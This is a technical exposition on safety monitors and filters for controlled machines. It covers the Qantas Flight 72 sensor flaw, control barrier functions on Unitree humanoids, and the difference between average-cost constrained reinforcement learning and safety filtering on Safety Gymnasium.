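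The A330 and the A340, which shared the algorithm, had flown over 28 million hours by 2009, and the ATSB knew of no other case in which false data from one unit had made them pitch down. One event in that time is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" failure, one that might seriously injure or kill a few occupants but would not destroy the aircraft. The ATSB therefore considered the record acceptable, although it called the flaw very undesirable. But a single event is weak evidence for a rate, and with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airbus's own target was below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and at that rate the chance of seeing any case in 28 million hours would be under 3%.

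In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a false pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It identified one cause, two units giving wrong angles at the same time, and calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. It left out the case in which a single unit was enough, which in fault-tree terms is a missing cut set.

Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier problem. In December 1991, an A340 test flight showed that an earlier algorithm could reject sensor 1 when it was right and the other two were wrong. Airbus's redesign added the 1.2-second memory. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the algorithm had to accept a new value after that.

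Airbus then reviewed, simulated and tested the new version and concluded that no single-unit failure could defeat it. Its engineers knew about spikes but had seen very few on any one flight, and the air data unit manufacturer's failure mode analysis did not list repeated spikes. The ATSB judged that the engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining all types of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. It acknowledged that this would be hard for a whole flight control system but thought it more justifiable for a small change or a safety-critical function. A safety filter has similar transitions when it takes control from a policy and gives it back.

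Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed the same symptoms. The fault recurred on another Qantas A330 that December. The crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus's new software still averages the readings from units 1 and 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second memory. It runs more consistency checks on the three values and rejects a unit whose angle readings oscillate. Qantas had the first version on all its A330s by November 2009.

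### Missed dangers and false interventions

A protective monitor can miss a real danger or act when there is none. Making it more sensitive reduces the first error but increases the second. When real danger is rare, most of a monitor's interventions will be unnecessary, even if it seldom raises a false alarm.

Suppose a real danger arises once in 100,000 hours. The monitor catches 99% of these dangers and intervenes falsely once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours it will stop 9.9 of 10 real dangers and make 100 false interventions, so 91% of its interventions are false. If p is the probability of danger in an hour, d the share of dangers caught and f the probability of a false intervention in a safe hour, the share of interventions that are justified is

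pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

For about half to be justified, false interventions would have to be as rare as the danger itself.

The monitor may still be worth having. It prevents 9.9 accidents but causes 100 false interventions, so it reduces overall harm if the average false intervention does less than about a tenth of the harm of an accident. Needlessly stopping a small rover delays it by a few seconds, whereas the first false intervention on Flight 72 threw people against the ceiling. If a higher threshold cut the false interventions to 10 but caught only 9 of the real dangers, it would do less harm overall than the original threshold, provided a false intervention were more than 1% as harmful as an accident.

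False alarms also cluster, which an average rate does not show. The flight recorder captured 42 spikes in unit 1's angle of attack before landing, although it stored only one of the 16 values the unit sent each second. A broken sensor is likely to produce a second abnormal reading, so waiting for one gives less protection than it seems. The false warnings also reduced the crew's trust in the aircraft's systems. The crew left the second autopilot off, although the ATSB found that the fault would not have affected it between the dives.

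### What monitors need from their inputs

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats handling failures in a monitor's inputs as a critical part of the monitor's design. It uses the example of a system that automatically pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground. If the navigation unit fails, the system must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Engineers often give this job to a separate component. The ASTM F3269 standard (2021) lists an input manager alongside the safety monitor, and its example with a machine-learning autopilot separates assured from unassured data. NASA's diagram of the design also includes an input manager. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, 2022) distinguishes monitors that check sensor data from those that check whether a controller's output is right for its input. The second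 kind alone would not have prevented the dives, because the flight computers processed the false angle as specified.

One way to check an input is to compare it with a different type of sensor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests comparing a distance measured by lidar, which uses laser light, with one from a stereo camera. The benefit depends on how the monitor combines the two. Suppose each sensor on its own would give the monitor in the example above the same error rates:

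| The monitor intervenes if | Real dangers caught, out of 10 | False interventions in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor indicates danger | 9.9 | 100 |
| Either of two sensors does | Almost 10 | 200 |
| Both do, with independent errors | 9.8 | About 0.01 |
| Both do, and 5% of false alarms are shared | 9.8 | About 5 |

Requiring the sensors to agree misses an average of 0.1 more real dangers but removes nearly all the false interventions, provided that the sensors rarely fail together. It also means more equipment to buy, calibrate and maintain. Sensors that measure in different ways or places will sometimes disagree even when both are working, as the A330's did in sideways flight, and with only two sensors, their readings aren't enough to determine which one is wrong.

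Plausibility checks, like those Hobbs and colleagues required for the formation flight, need no extra sensor and can also test whether data are still arriving. The ATSB noted that range checks or rate limits on each unit's angle, or a comparison with the aircraft's pitch, might have prevented the dives or made them less severe. But a check strict enough to reject every false value may also reject a real extreme, when protection is most needed. Checks also take computing time. The air data unit's manufacturer considered comparing each outgoing value and label with the expected ones, but in testing this interfered with the unit's fastest tasks, so the manufacturer chose to make an existing self-test more sensitive instead.

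The designer must also decide what happens after a check rejects a value. The A330 briefly relied on an old value and was vulnerable when that period ended. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that monitors can fail through stale information or wrong thresholds, and requires designers to specify what happens when they do. Even if a policy is trained to work with missing sensors, someone or something still has to recognise that a reading is false, and unit 1 had marked its false angles as valid.

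Limits on the monitor's authority reduce the damage when the other measures fail. On the A330, stall protection below 500 feet acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for 2 seconds. The computers rejected a unit after 1 second of false data, so spikes from one unit could not trigger a dive below that height. The high-speed function was inactive during a landing approach. In Airbus's simulations of a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The same limits also restrict justified interventions. In a real stall below 500 feet, the protection would wait 2 seconds even though the aircraft had little height to lose.

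## Barrier functions on a walking robot

A control barrier function expresses a machine's margin of safety as one number and limits how fast that number may fall. Safety filters use it to correct a policy's commands many times a second. Since 2025, researchers at the California Institute of Technology have also used such a filter to train policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and then had the robot walk without it. They hope the policies have by then learned to issue commands the filter would not change.

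### How fast a margin may shrink

The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. The safe set has to lie within the recoverable set, so for the cart approaching a wall, h must allow for the braking distance. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the strongest deceleration the brakes can give, a suitable choice is

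h = d − v²/2a.

This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command. The positive constant γ has nothing to do with the discount in a reward. When the margin is large, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at zero h may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks for ever without reaching zero, so the cart stays in the safe set. If a disturbance does push h below zero, the same condition requires it to rise again.

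Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a),

and for a cart moving towards the wall the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

Full braking, u = −a, always satisfies this inside the safe set, because it keeps h constant.

Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, whereas the weaker brakes in the earlier example could not have stopped it in time. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the margin h is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 metres. With γ at 1 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 2 × (0.5/2 − 1) = −1.5 metres per second squared. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1, the filter replaces it with braking at 1.5, three quarters of the maximum. With γ at 4, the limit would be zero, so the cart could coast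 for now but would have to brake harder later.

A robot with many motors usually has many permitted commands, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 and the limits of the motors.

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a sum of squares under conditions that are linear in u. With a single barrier and no motor limits, a short formula gives the solution. Suppose a robot that can set its own velocity is 0.4 metres from an obstacle, and γ is 1. It may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 0.7 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the 0.7 to 0.4 and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged.

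### Choosing h and trusting the model

The obvious choice for the cart, h = d, does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the command. The condition is therefore the same whether the cart brakes or accelerates. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a function only a candidate barrier function until someone has shown that, at every state in the safe set, a command within the machine's real limits satisfies the condition. Kim argues that many published safety guarantees lack this proof and so assume what they are meant to prove.

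Kim simulated a robot that, like the cart, could only accelerate and brake at a limited rate, and sent it through fields of ten obstacles. A simple rule that checked whether the robot's position would be clear 0.02 seconds later led to collisions in 87 to 93% of runs. A barrier that accounted for velocity prevented all collisions at its most cautious settings, but at aggressive ones the robot crashed in up to 82% of runs. When Kim modelled a robot that could change its velocity instantly, neither method led to any collisions, so such a model is a very easy test of a barrier.

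Formulating a barrier function generally requires a model of the system, as Kushwaha and Biron (2025) note in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, although an approximate model can stand in for a complete one. An error in the model can make the filter brake too late. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn and now slow it by only 1.5 metres per second every second, while the filter still uses 2. At 1 metre from the wall and 2 metres per second, the calculated h is zero, so the filter orders full braking, which should stop the cart just at the wall. The square of its speed there is instead 4 − 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 1, so it hits the wall at 1 metre per second. The cart needed 1.33 metres to stop, so it was already outside the true recoverable set when the filter ordered full braking.

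The designer could have put 1.5 into the formula from the start. A cart travelling steadily at 2 metres per second would then have to begin slowing 3.33 metres from the wall instead of 3.

Model error does less damage if the machine has strength in reserve. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) built a filter that keeps a robot's joints within their position, speed and torque limits and stops its limbs from hitting each other. They prove that if model errors change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most about δ/λ, where λ is a constant that works like γ. For example, with an error of 2 radians per second squared and λ at 20 per second, the excess is at most about 0.1 radians per second.

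They tested the filter on a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, with a policy already trained to respect the limits. On the real robot, the policy alone broke a limit 10.04 times a second. With the filter, the rate was 0.80 on the robot and zero in simulation, where the model was almost exact. The filter estimates outside forces with a slight delay, which Muraccioli and colleagues think probably contributes to the remaining violations when a foot strikes the ground. Their bound would not have helped the cart with worn brakes, because the cart was already braking as hard as it could.

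### Training with the filter and walking without it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for not running a filter on a humanoid. Estimates of the robot's position are noisy, solving an optimisation at every step takes computing power, and a policy trained without the filter may behave too cautiously once it is added. The computing load is a weak objection to a filter with a single barrier, which needs only the short formula. The noise is a real difficulty, because a filter given a false position can turn a good command into a bad one, as the flight computers did on Qantas Flight 72.

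In their method the policy proposes a velocity at each step of training, the filter calculates the nearest permitted velocity, and the simulated robot carries out the filtered one. The reward then includes the term

min(dh/dt + γh, 0) + exp(−‖u_policy − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

with dh/dt calculated for the command the policy proposed. The "min" part is zero for a permitted command and grows more negative the further the command breaks the condition. The rest is zero if the filter changed nothing and approaches −1 for a large correction, with σ setting the scale. Since the robot moves as the filter dictates, an unsafe proposal costs points without bringing the robot any closer to its goal. Policies for the simulated pendulum described earlier failed when a backup silently replaced their bad commands, and this penalty supplies the missing information.

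Yang and colleagues compared four ways of training a point-like robot to cross a flat area with obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts and counted how often it reached the goal.

| Trained with | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

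A policy trained with the filter but without the penalty did worse when run without the filter than one that had never had a filter, because it had come to depend on the corrections. The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement in the policies that ran without the filter, since the gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance. Training with the filter helped when random disturbances pushed the robot. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which would matter on a real machine.

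### The Unitree G1 on obstacles and stairs

For the humanoid, Yang and colleagues trained a network that sets target positions for the 12 joints of the lower body 50 times a second. The barriers describe only a small part of the robot. For walking among obstacles, h is the gap between a circle around the robot and a circle around the nearest obstacle, and the command is the robot's horizontal velocity. For stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the face of the next step, because catching a toe on that face is a common failure.

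On the real robot, the policy ran without a filter. A depth camera located obstacles, and the G1 steered away from them even when its operator's velocity command would have taken it into one. The robot climbed 14-centimetre steps made of wooden pallets, using only its internal sensors to detect them. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors and 30-centimetre steps. With a policy trained without the barrier, it clipped its feet on the 30-centimetre steps and stumbled.

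These runs are demonstrations, with no success rate reported. The stair training also rewarded the robot for lifting its feet according to the height of the step ahead and penalised force on the swinging foot. If the comparison policy was trained without these changes, their absence may explain part of its failure on the high steps.

Kim's criticism applies to the obstacle barrier, which treats the G1 as though it could change its velocity instantly. A walking robot needs time to stop, and the gap between two circles does not account for the stopping time. The policy trained in a simulation of the whole body, so it could learn to slow down early, but the barrier did not require it to.

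Moving obstacles make it harder to choose a barrier. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one that depends on the relative velocity of the robot and obstacle as well as the distance between them. The paper also argues against executing filtered commands during training, because the policy then rarely experiences the situations its own commands would lead to. Its method executes the policy's command and uses the filtered one only to calculate the reward.

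In simulation with up to 20 moving obstacles, Park and colleagues' policy for the G1 reached a 95% success rate after 114 million training steps. Their adaptation of CBF-RL reached only 72.3% after 600 million, partly because it added up the penalties for all the obstacles. When they counted only the most dangerous obstacle, CBF-RL reached 95% after 277 million steps. With faster obstacles, however, only their own method reached 95%.

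A real G1 then walked through a group of five pedestrians without a filter. It reached its goal without touching anyone, although h fell below zero three times. In one case a pedestrian appeared to be walking faster than any obstacle in training. In the other two, the tracking software misjudged the outline of people standing close together and reported a movement that had not happened. A filter using the same data would have had to react to this false movement.

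### Keeping the filter in operation

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, did the reverse of CBF-RL by training a policy without a filter and adding one in operation. The policy had to fly one small spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on the other's surface. Small drones in a netted laboratory stood in for the spacecraft, with one metre in the room representing 65 metres in space.

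The barrier against collisions is the cart's in another form. Each spacecraft counts as a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so if their centres are D metres apart, the approach speed may be at most

√(2a(D − 10)),

with a at 0.078 metres per second squared. At 20 metres this allows 1.25 metres per second. Further barriers kept the spacecraft from straying too far and limited its speed, to about 0.24 metres per second at that distance.

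To test the filter, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the policy with a controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. When the filter received simulated positions, it stopped the simulated spacecraft at the 10-metre boundary, although the drone copying its path strayed slightly inside. When the filter received the drone's measured position, both crossed the boundary and then settled close to it. Neither continued to a collision, because the barrier condition requires h to rise when it is negative. Crossing the boundary still meant leaving the safe set, which the filter would have prevented with an exact model and exact measurements. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using barriers that allow for disturbances.

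When the learned policy was in control, the filter often had to enforce the speed limits, which had not been part of training. The spacecraft then flew a tighter orbit and missed some of the points, but it used less fuel. In a run with measured positions, the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall. The inspection filter had no barrier for the wall, but a separate filter designed for the drones prevented the crash.

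### Whether a trained policy keeps the guarantee

As in the Simplex design, the proof that h stays positive does not depend on where the commands come from. If a policy's own commands met the condition at every state in the safe set, a filter would never change them and could be removed. Training with the filter and the penalty pushes a policy towards this. Yang and colleagues add that a policy trained on noisy readings can learn commands that remain safe despite the noise, whereas a simple filter treats each reading as exact.

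However, nobody has shown that any of these policies meets the condition everywhere, and the tests suggest that they do not. The policy trained with both filter and penalty failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts with the filter off, and in 10 with it on. Yang and colleagues' mathematical result covers only the filtered commands, in a simulator that advances in small time steps, and not the commands the network gives without the filter. Kim calls such a policy "safety-informed" and points out that even a million successful trials would not prove that the next one will succeed.

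The penalty is also only one term in the reward, so other terms can outweigh it. In the flat obstacle course, moving towards the goal at full speed earned 20 points a step. Under the published formula, exceeding the permitted approach speed by 0.1 subtracted about 14. A policy trained with the penalty alone could therefore earn more reward by cutting a corner.

How strict a barrier penalty a policy can tolerate depends on what it can perceive. *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls it saw only through a camera on its head. In simulated tests where the robot had to walk back to its place between throws, a policy trained without a barrier penalty avoided 86% of them. A mild penalty for letting the ball approach any part of the body too quickly raised this to 89%, while a stricter one, based on how each joint would have to move, lowered it to 76%. When the policies received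 the ball's exact position, the one with the stricter penalty avoided 95% of throws and the one without a barrier penalty avoided 96%.

With the mild penalty and no filter, the real robot dodged 19 of 20 hand-thrown balls. With so few throws, the true hit rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A policy that runs without the filter loses the guarantee but keeps a lower failure rate, which has to be measured as for any other policy. The guarantee may be weak anyway, because on a humanoid it depends on a simplified model and on sensor readings that can be wrong. Kim compared how often the robot fails with and without the filter, using a simulated robot crossing a crowd of 20 moving obstacles and 500 runs for each combination.

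| Training | Collisions without a filter | Collisions with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With a barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter reduced collisions by more than the penalty did, and adding the penalty to the filter brought a further benefit small enough to be chance. About one filtered run in ten still ended in a collision, even though the simulated robot could set its own velocity. Kim's list of possible reasons includes the delay between one command and the next and conflicts between the barriers for different obstacles.

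### When no command is permitted

Weak motors, like conflicting barriers, can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second when a person steps out 0.8 metres ahead. The margin h is now −0.2, and the barrier condition requires braking at 2.2 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 2, so the program has no solution. The sensible response is to brake fully anyway, which reduces the speed at impact to 0.9 metres per second, but the program does not include this fallback.

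When a calculation has no solution, engineers can relax the condition slightly. During training, Park and colleagues did this for the 0.4% of calculations that had no solution. But the relaxed condition no longer guarantees that h stays positive, and violating the original condition as little as possible now does not necessarily minimize harm later.

One recent filter addresses this case directly. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, begin with a measure of harm, such as how far any part of the robot enters a protected region. A neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the greatest harm that will ever occur if the robot takes command a in state s and does its best to avoid harm from then on. If Q is zero or less, a safe future exists. Another network acts as the filter. Its training minimises

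‖a − a_policy‖² + λ · max(Q(s, a) + δ, 0),

where δ is a small margin and λ a large weight. As long as a safe command exists, the filter can bring the second term to zero and stay as close as possible to the policy's command. If none exists, the second term is positive for every command, and the large λ drives the filter towards the one with the least predicted harm. For a filter that minimised this expression exactly, Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm would exceed the lowest achievable value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest difference between two commands. For the cart, with commands between −2 and 2 and λ at 1,000, that is 0.016.

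This approach also avoids having to find h, because the network learns from experience which states are recoverable. Unlike CBF-RL, it keeps the filter in operation. The policy trains with the filter but is rewarded only for its task, so it adapts to the corrections without having to weigh safety against performance.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated object much like the cart, which had to stay within 1 metre of a central point while the reward encouraged movement further out. It stayed inside from every start that allowed a safe outcome. It overshot by an average of 0.15 metres from 350 starts that did not, the same as the best possible controller. A barrier that ignored the limit on acceleration kept 99.95% of the runs that could have stayed safe within the limit at a cautious setting, and none at a faster one. The learned filter was also sensitive to its setting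 λ, and almost no run stayed safe when λ was a quarter of its chosen value.

Next, a simulated G1 robot with 29 joints walked near regions that represented people. Without a filter, it stayed out of those regions in 80.4% of runs. With the learned filter, about two runs in 4,096 were unsafe, and the robot kept 97% of its reward. A conventional barrier function based on a simplified model was equally safe at its cautious settings, but the robot then kept at most 90% of its reward.

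A harder test began each run with a push. The learned filter kept the robot out of the protected regions in 85.5% of runs and the best conventional barrier in 84.5%, a difference that may be due to chance. In the runs where every method failed, the learned filter let the robot intrude slightly less on average, though results varied widely. The learned filter stood out more in how the robot responded to a strong push, giving up its balance and falling away from the protected region. A real G1 beside a stack of boxes did the same, but stayed upright after a lighter push.

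Zhang and colleagues give no statistics for the real robot. They claim no formal guarantee, since the estimate of Q may be wrong. Their filter always returns a command, but that command is not guaranteed to be safe, even when a safe one exists. The choice of command also depends on how harm is defined. They treated a fall as safe if the robot landed outside the protected region, and their measure ignores the force of a collision, so a hand brushing someone's sleeve counts the same as the whole robot falling on them if both reach equally far into the region.

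## Average-cost limits and safety filters compared on Safety Gymnasium

Engineers use a safety filter to keep a machine out of dangerous states at every moment. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning aims only to keep the average amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Researchers have tried both approaches on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

### Robots, hazards and costs

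*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark, which extends an earlier one from OpenAI. Its robots include a simple point-like machine, a car with two driven wheels, a racing car and two four-legged walkers. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or drive round a circle. It meets pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and "hazards", areas of floor that it can cross but should avoid. In the velocity tasks, a simulated body such as a humanoid earns reward for running fast but has to stay within a speed limit.

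After every step, the simulator returns a reward and a cost, which is typically 1 for each rule the robot is breaking. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the usual limit is a total cost of 25, so a robot can spend 2.5% of a full run inside a hazard and still pass. Adding up costs this way suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as heat, better than it suits collisions, because the first collision may already be a disaster.

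### A price on unsafe behaviour

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, commands, rewards and fixed probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the present state and command. Adding a limit on cost makes it a constrained Markov decision process, in which the algorithm looks for a policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

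where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost of a run and d is the limit.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise the combined score

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and after each batch of runs it adjusts the multiplier too:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the average cost in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violations. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

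Robots exceed the cost limit during training because the multiplier λ starts low, at 0.001 in the software that Ji and colleagues supply. On a task where the point robot has to reach goals, a policy trained without any limit earned a reward of 26.3 per run at a cost of 48.2. At the starting λ, that cost takes only 0.05 points off the score. A policy trained with a multiplier ended at a reward of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9. On these figures, the safer policy scores higher only once λ exceeds 7.3/25.3, or about 0.29. Until then, crossing hazards gives the higher score, and λ rises only after the robot has gone over the limit. Ji and colleagues note that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but can stop the robot from learning the task.

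The multiplier λ also tends to overshoot. Its update adds up past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller, so λ keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle of violations and excessive caution. Adding proportional and derivative terms reduced the swings in Ji and colleagues' tests. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a further reduction with a controller that also estimates disturbances, though only in simulation.

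Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts how much the policy can change in one update, which bounds how far its average cost can exceed the limit. Ji and colleagues compared CPO with PPO, a standard algorithm without a cost limit, and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier. The table gives some of their results, with reward before the slash and cost after it.

| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
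|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 26.3 / 48 | 12.5 / 38 | 20.5 / 27 |
| Four-legged robot reaching goals | 43.1 / 57 | 2.0 / 0 | 12.7 / 12 |
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 7,014 / 933 | 3,025 / 0 | 2,738 / 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian left the point robot's cost well above the limit of 25 and made the four-legged robot so cautious that it achieved almost nothing. The method did better on the six velocity tasks, where it cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% on average. Some of the lost reward was unavoidable because those tasks reward speed.

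### The worst runs

A policy can meet an average-cost limit and still have some very high-cost runs. Suppose 99 of 100 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100. The average is 1, well within a limit of 5. Conditional value at risk, a measure widely used in finance, averages only the worst runs. The worst 5% here are five runs, one with a cost of 100 and four with a cost of 0, so their average is 20, which exceeds the limit.

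| Costs in 100 runs | Average | Runs costing more than 5 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | 1 | None | 1 |
| 20 in five runs, 0 in the rest | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 in one run, 0 in the rest | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The average cost of the worst 5% of runs separates the steady policy from the two erratic ones, which the plain average cannot do. Unlike a count of runs over the limit, it also reflects how bad the bad runs are. But it is still an average, so five moderate accidents count the same as one severe accident. A limit of 5 on this measure would allow a run costing 100 once in every 400 runs, compared with once in 20 under the same limit on the plain average.

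Estimating the average cost takes a lot of data when costly runs are rare. If one run in a hundred is costly, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no costly runs, which makes the estimate zero, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which makes it at least 40. Getting within about 10% of the true value takes around 100 costly runs, or about 10,000 runs in total.

Training on the measure has the same problem. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods discard all but the worst runs, so at the 5% level they discard 95 of every 100. The policy then cannot learn from the runs that went best.

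Statistical assumptions can partly make up for the missing data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve from extreme value theory to the few worst results and use it to estimate the risk. In a simulated financial problem, this led to smaller losses in extreme markets than training on the raw average of the worst results. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the curve describes results worse than any in the data.

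Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead use the mean μ and variance σ² of all the runs. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a run's cost reaches a limit ℓ above the mean is at most

σ²/[σ² + (ℓ − μ)²].

The bound holds for any distribution of costs, and the estimate is more stable when violations are rare. The bound is conservative, though. In the example where one run has a cost of 100, μ is 1 and σ² is 99, so for a limit of 5 the bound is 99/(99 + 16), or 86%, although only 1% of runs exceed the limit.

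Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst runs of five standard algorithms on three of the benchmark's navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy 100 times, and the ten worst runs had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, depending on the algorithm and task. On the point robot's goal task, CPO kept its average cost to 19, within the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. It also earned only 2.9 points, too few to be useful.

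CPO on that task was the only combination whose plain average cost met the limit. Three other algorithms scored about 25.5 points there at an average cost of 47 to 52, close to what Ji and colleagues measured for a policy with no limit. The multipliers or other constraints apparently did little, so these results are weak evidence about the worst runs of policies that do meet an average limit.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including some based on the worst runs, in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. The reward fell towards zero before the worst runs came within the limit. On two velocity tasks, several methods, including simply training with a lower limit, brought the worst tenth of runs within the limit and kept the reward high. This seems to be because a running robot can easily be both fast enough and safe in the same run. Runs that were both safe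 and productive were rare in the navigation tasks, perhaps because the hazards lay where the robot had to go.

### A filter that costs no performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, drop the average limit altogether. In what they call a safety-critical Markov decision process, the policy must maximise expected reward subject to

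Pr(sₜ is not a failure state, for every t) = 1.

A safety filter can enforce this. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance the policy eventually reaches, although many researchers have assumed that overriding a policy's commands must hold back its learning. Their perfect filter always outputs a command that keeps the next state inside the largest recoverable set, and it never changes a command that would have done so anyway.

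The proof treats the filter as part of the environment in which the policy learns. Every run is safe because it starts in the recoverable set and no filtered command can take the system out of it. The filtered environment is still a Markov decision process, because the same command in the same state always gives the same probabilities for the next state. Any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges here too, as long as it still explores enough.

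The last step concerns the reward. With φ(s, a) as the filter's output for command a in state s, the best achievable value in the filtered world satisfies

V\*(s) = max over a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V\*(s′)]}.

Suppose a robot has five possible commands. Three are safe and would lead to total rewards of 4, 7 and 9, and the filter replaces each of the other two with the safe command worth 4. The policy then chooses among 4, 7, 9, 4 and 4, while a policy restricted to safe commands would choose among 4, 7 and 9. The maximum is 9 in both cases. The filter leaves the maximum unchanged in every state, so the two problems have the same equation for V\*, which has only one solution when the discount is below 1. The best policy for the filtered problem, run through the filter, therefore gets as much total reward as the best policy that never fails.

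The filter has to stay on, because the policy may never learn which of its own commands are unsafe. In the CBF-RL tests, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty came to depend on the filter. The theorem also describes only the end of training, not how quickly a filtered policy learns.

### Zero violations in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the benchmark's car on two tasks inside a square wall. In one, the car had to reach a goal while avoiding four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle. They first trained a backup policy for two million steps to avoid failure, together with a network that estimated how safe each state was. They then built two filters, one of which relied on the network's estimate. The other applied the Simplex rule with the learned backup policy. It simulated the proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the backup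 policy, and allowed the command only if the car could safely come almost to a halt.

The task policy then trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle, five times each. It never broke a rule with the simulating filter. It broke some with the network-based filter, but fewer than either CPO or an ordinary algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation. The filtered policies ended with rewards at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle, the policy with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting time driving into the wall.

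The count of zero excludes the two million steps used to train the backup policy, which are 13 to 20 times as many as the task training took. A developer can train the backup policy once and reuse it for other tasks if the robot and the failure states stay the same. The goal task was also easier than the one Tetteh and Fleming used, because the wall, pillars and goal never moved, while their task had a new layout in every run.

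### Whether a perfect filter is available

The theorem assumes that the filter uses the largest recoverable set, which engineers can compute for about six variables at most. The car's sensors supply 40 or 72 readings, depending on the task, so Oh and colleagues had to approximate the filter with neural networks. Their simulating filter guarantees safety because a halted car is safe and the simulator's predictions are accurate. It is not perfect in the theorem's sense, however, because it blocks any command after which its backup cannot stop the car, even if a better backup could.

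Blocking safe commands can reduce reward. If the filter in the example with five commands also replaced the one worth 9, the best remaining command would be worth 7. The theorem does not bound this loss for a nearly perfect filter. The experiments suggest that the loss can be small, but a humanoid or an aircraft cannot simply halt, so the known recoverable states may be a much smaller part of all recoverable states.

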